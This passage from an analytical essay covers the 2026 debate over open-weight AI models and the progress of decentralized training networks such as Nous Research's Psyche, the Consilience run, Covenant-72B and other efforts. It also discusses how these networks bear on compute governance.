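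The industry responded on July 24 with a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz, but not Nous. Microsoft published a much longer list that includes Nous, Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Google and OpenAI joined the day after the letter came out, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by August 2.

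Much of the letter resembles Nous's essay. The signatories warn against putting advanced AI behind a small number of closed models, point out that intruders can breach those models, and argue that a broad community of researchers will find more flaws. But by concentration they mean weak competition, dependence on a few suppliers, and single points of failure, while Nous's essay is about surveillance, corrupt governments and the abuse of power. The letter doesn't suggest that the American government might be a danger to its own citizens, which would have been out of place in a request for that government's help.

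Unlike Nous's 2024 essay, the letter also concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer can't control a model after releasing it and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories still reject a ban, mainly because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also ask for access to computing power for startups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets and tests, neither of which Nous requests in its essay.

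Many of the signatories stood to gain from open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) found that the original 25 included chip, server and cloud companies, whose products people need to run open models, and developers that already published model weights. OpenAI's motive is less clear, because two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the company as warning policymakers about powerful open weights. OpenAI wanted openness within a national framework that it hadn't defined. It could sign because the letter opposes only "premature" restrictions, without saying when they would stop being premature. Nous gained powerful allies, but they had agreed to much less than its essay argues for.

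Willison thought it reasonable for the signatories to worry about government limits, given what had happened to Claude Fable 5, a closed model. Anthropic had to withdraw it for almost three weeks in June after the Commerce Department used export controls against it. The episode supports Nous's argument better than anything in the letter does, since the government had to pressure only one company to take the model away from everyone. The podcast Raoul Pal the Journey Man describes Quesnelle as being on a mission to stop nation-states from controlling AI through a select few companies.

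### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weights models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where a vaccine campaign takes years.

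Amodei's greatest fear is also about concentrated power. He worries that an authoritarian government will build AI stronger than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He argued that whether the weights are open hardly matters to this risk, because the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security service. A ban on American companies using Chinese models wouldn't prevent that. It also wouldn't stop terrorists, since they are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses.

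He asked for three other measures. The first was to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and crack down on smuggling. The second was to act against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers), which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow. The third was to require testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

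The first two would also help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors, so Nous could fairly question its motives again. The testing proposal matters more for open models in general. Amodei spoke well of industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Such an exemption might cover Hermes, but not the large models Nous builds on. Nous would then depend on other companies passing the tests, much as it would have under SB 1047.

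Equal rules would also burden open models more. Nobody can recall open weights, so a test of them has to be right the first time and allow for whatever people do to the model afterwards. Amodei would presumably answer that the extra burden reflects an extra risk, and he says testing should establish how large that risk is. Nous's essay presents regulation mainly as a choice between freedom and licences, and doesn't address a proposal like this one.

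For now, the signatories got most of what they wanted. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported that after an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. In August it left open models out of its voluntary framework for AI developers, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That didn't settle what would happen to Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that sanctions and blacklisting would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft.

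## Has decentralized training spread power over AI?

Nous builds Hermes on open-weight models that Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance (the Chinese company behind TikTok) paid to train. These companies could stop publishing new models. Nous could keep using the old ones, but they would soon fall behind. Much of the power over open models therefore stays with the few companies that can afford to train them.

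Nous wants to end this dependence by having many owners of computers train a model together. In *Democratizing AI*, its description of the Psyche network, Nous argues that enormous amounts of computing power sit idle around the world. Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, make the idea plausible. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the group estimated that the world had the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that the largest data centres each held less than 2% of them. The main difficulty is getting the chips outside those data centres to work together.

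### How Nous cuts the traffic

A language model is trained in many small steps. At each step, the training software takes a batch of text and calculates how to adjust every parameter so that the model would predict that text better. These adjustments are called the gradient. When many machines share the work, each processes a different part of the batch, and they must then combine their gradients to keep their copies of the model identical.

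A gradient has one number for every parameter, so each exchange involves a huge amount of data. Chips in a data centre can make an exchange several times a second. Epoch AI calculated that over a typical home connection, one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

Nous's first solution was DeMo, short for "decoupled momentum". Momentum is a running average of past gradients, which training software uses to smooth out the corrections. DeMo lets each machine keep its own momentum and share only the most important parts of it:

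1. Each machine trains on its share of the text and adds the new gradient to its momentum.
2. It rewrites the momentum as a sum of waves, using the same mathematical operation that JPEG uses to compress a photograph.
3. It sends the sizes and positions of the largest waves to the other machines. The smaller ones stay behind and can build up until they are worth sending.
4. Every machine turns the waves back into an approximate gradient and corrects its copy of the model.

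JPEG saves space mainly by discarding fine detail, which most photographs don't need. DeMo instead sends the largest waves, whatever their frequency, because always dropping the same frequencies would bias a model over time.

DisTrO, the family of methods that grew out of DeMo, reduces the traffic by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, according to Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*. For Psyche, Nous cut it by a further factor of more than three by sending only the position and sign (plus or minus) of each chosen wave, leaving out its size, which turned out to add almost nothing useful. Psyche's machines also begin the next step while still exchanging results from the last one, so a slow connection doesn't have to leave them idle.

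### Organising strangers

Psyche's coordinator is a program on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It keeps the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next, and provides the random numbers that determine who trains on which text. The machines that do the training, called clients, send their results directly to one another. At each step, some clients also act as witnesses and report to the coordinator whether the others have delivered their work. The run pauses periodically, perhaps every 500 steps, so that newcomers can download the current model and others can leave for better-paid jobs.

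Malhotra, who considers crypto payments essential to such a run, told Schwartz that the payments would get people to use their idle machines "less as a donation but more as a transaction". At its peak, Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had more computing power than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. Epoch AI estimates that a network of that size could do only about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. A network with as much invested in hardware as Bitcoin, which pays its participants, could reach 3 × 10^27. These comparisons are rough, but they support Malhotra's view that donations won't be enough.

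### The Consilience run

Nous announced that Psyche's first big run would train Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. The run would therefore take about 6 × 40 billion × 20 trillion, or 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, so the bill that Nous's founders fought would not have covered even this run.

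Nous trained Consilience on far fewer than the planned 20 trillion tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the version they tested was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the plan. That works out at 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's estimated range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest decentralized runs.

The model was also weak. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four possible answers to each question, it scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model trained with less than a third as much computation, scored 41.7%. Lidin and colleagues were promoting a rival model, but they tested a public copy of Consilience, so anyone can check the results. Nous had left out the final stage of training on selected data that usually raises such scores, because it thought that stage might make the model less creative.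 Consilience came close to Llama 2 7B on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, with 76.1% against 78.7%.

Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run ever and said the company was moving "from provability to performance". The next runs were small experiments to find the best mix of training data. By October 2025 the Psyche Foundation, which publishes the network's models, had not updated Consilience since August, and the foundation's newer models had only 4 billion parameters. Consilience is good evidence that a large model can be trained over the internet, but it gave nobody a reason to stop using Meta's or Alibaba's models.

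### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that frontier models such as Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much computation as the largest decentralized training runs. The computation used in decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years.

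Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralized training to catch up with centralized training this decade. It thinks that engineers can probably overcome slow connections, even for frontier-sized models, but that network operators will struggle to gather enough chips. Decentralized training also wastes some computation. With DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method in which machines synchronise less often, going from one group of chips to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. Large companies can avoid most of this waste by building data centres, so they have little reason to join in.

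The best result of 2026 came from Covenant AI, a startup that trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues report that the model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B, and that anyone with the right hardware could join the training without approval. But joining required eight Nvidia B200 chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost at about $50 an hour and says almost no one can take part on those terms.

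Cruz was presenting a competing method that splits the model into pieces, so that each participant needs only one chip, at $1.25 an hour. His company, Macrocosmos, tried it on a model with 100 billion parameters, but used chips it had rented itself in five American data centres and stopped after about two days to save money. Pluralis Research, another startup, came closer to having ordinary people train a model together. *Agora* (2026) describes its 40-day open run on 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, but the resulting model was much smaller.

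| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of SB 1047's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience, as planned | 40 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 4.8% |
| Consilience, as tested | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.29% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.48% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.026% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 0.0007% |
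| Marin, as planned (one donor's chips) | 23 billion in use at a time, of 535 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5% |

If the computation used in decentralized training had kept growing 20-fold a year, the largest run would have reached nearly 6 × 10^24 FLOP by August 2026, a year after Nous last updated Consilience. Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that. The Pluralis and Macrocosmos runs used even less, although neither was meant to set a record for computation. One year is too short to show that the trend has ended, but these results give no reason to be more optimistic than Epoch AI was.

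Marin, the last run in the table, is open but not decentralized. Its developers publish their code, experiments and training logs as they go. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, donated the computing power. With that gift, Marin planned to use five times as much computation as Covenant AI's whole network did. Funding from a rich donor seems more likely than a decentralized network to produce good open models soon, but it makes the project depend on the donor.

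### Who runs the network?

Spreading training across many owners' hardware doesn't automatically give those owners a say in the decisions. Nous chose the design of Consilience and the text it learned from. According to Nous Research, Psyche's trial network would begin with screened providers and open to everyone "over time". The company's earlier test run, in 2024, used machines from Oracle, Lambda and other cloud companies, not the individuals with spare computers that people might imagine when they hear about democratizing AI.

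Nous has good reason to screen contributors, because it can't yet reliably check their work. Two machines that train correctly on the same text will get slightly different results, because chips round numbers differently. Psyche therefore has to accept any result close enough to the expected one. If the margin is too narrow, it will reject honest contributors, and if it is too wide, an attacker could push the model slightly in some direction at every step. Nous Research has a theoretical model for verification but called a practical version "still an open problem". Until somebody solves it, whoever decides which contributors to trust has a lot of power over the training run.

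Covenant AI got further with this. Its software tests a sample of the contributions to see whether each one makes the model better at predicting text, then uses the results to choose which contributors to include. That let strangers take part, but it didn't settle who controlled Bittensor, the blockchain it ran on. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control and of cutting off token payments to Covenant AI's projects. Steeves responded without addressing the accusations, so they remain one side's account.

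The part of Bittensor that Covenant AI had used survived its departure. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, independent participants competed there from June to August to improve a 10-billion-parameter model, and 203 of their 2,163 attempts replaced the best version so far.

Contributors to Psyche have some protection if Nous takes a run in a direction they dislike. Each client downloads the model to train it, so contributors could keep the latest copy and continue without the company. They would need enough computing power between them, and Nous's screened providers are the most likely to have it.

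### Back to other companies' models

Nous described its small experiments as preparation for new foundation models of its own. Meanwhile, it used Psyche to further train ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B model, producing Hermes 4.3. In *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, Nous calls this its first production model whose further training took place entirely on Psyche. The 24 participating machines were in data centres and communicated over the open internet.

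Nous trained the model twice, once on Psyche and once in the traditional way, and reports that the Psyche version did better on a range of tests. It published both versions for comparison. The two also used different optimizers, the software that turns gradients into corrections, so the result doesn't show that spreading out the machines improved the model. It suggests, though, that a company can do this work without a large data centre and lose little or no quality. This makes Nous less dependent on cloud companies that rent out big clusters, but no less dependent on ByteDance.

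Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) reports that the "Western values" version of Alibaba's Qwen adopted the Chinese state's account in 0.9% of its answers, down from 22%, as judged by another AI model. A small company can therefore change a model's politics a great deal without paying for the original training, which is a real form of power. But Nous still depends on companies like Alibaba, which it thanked for providing the "raw materials". It can switch suppliers if one stops publishing models, but not if they all do.

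Hermes Agent, the software behind much of the company's recent growth, is a free program that people can run on their own computers. It remembers their projects and carries out tasks for them. In *Hermes Agent*, Nous Research also advertises paid plans with access to more than 300 models. If users can switch models and keep the same assistant, they gain another kind of independence because they rely less on any single AI company. But the agent still needs a capable model, and a closed model remains under its developer's control.

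### Would governments lose control?

Compute governance, or regulating AI through the chips and computation it needs, works best when those chips are in a few large buildings. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that two developments could weaken it. In distributed training, one company links several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many owners contribute machines and no central body coordinates them. Distributed training will probably strengthen the leading companies, because it helps them get around limits on the electricity available in one place.

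The second could spread dangerous capabilities, especially if companies such as Meta stopped publishing weights and decentralized networks took over from them. Kryś and colleagues also worry that decentralized systems could be hard to shut down. Even when a model's weights are public, running it on a large scale takes specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres that a government can find. A network with no centre might train or run a model without anyone a government could order to stop. No network was that decentralized when they wrote, including Psyche, which screened its providers.

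They also accept Nous's main point, that cheap models owned jointly by many people could protect individuals and whole countries from losing economic and political power. They take no position on whether decentralizing AI is good overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in time.

A network 1,000 times behind the frontier poses little threat to regulation and does little to limit the power of OpenAI or a government. If it caught up, it would give Nous the check on power it wants, but it would also give regulators the problem that Kryś and colleagues describe.

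In April 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that decentralized training "will alter the political economy of superintelligence", since much AI policy assumes that only a few organisations can train powerful systems. He also predicted a decentralized run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by that December, which was about right, as Covenant AI was already training its model by then. He was more cautious when he reviewed the finished model in *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026). Training it took perhaps 160 chips, while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands, and he wrote that decentralized training would have to catch up before it could change who is at the frontier. He could imagine it producing many of the models on people's own devices, while the cloud mostly runs closed ones.

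In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that fears about decentralized training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough computation for a frontier model, even across several sites, so governments have few companies to watch. This is a strong answer to the worry about distributed training. It applies less to volunteer networks, although the cost of chips is an obstacle for them too.

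Both arguments are about frontier models, but a law might also need to cover smaller ones. Epoch AI warns that decentralized projects limit the reach of rules that depend on training happening in large data centres. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is still far above any training run these networks have done. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 might lead to a much lower threshold, which could apply to runs like Covenant AI's, where it would be harder to say who should comply.

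Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scores for its answers, could also make decentralized training more practical. It suits scattered computers better because the machines that produce the attempts don't need to exchange updates nearly as often. Prime Intellect, another startup, has already used more than 800 machines in this way to further train QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.
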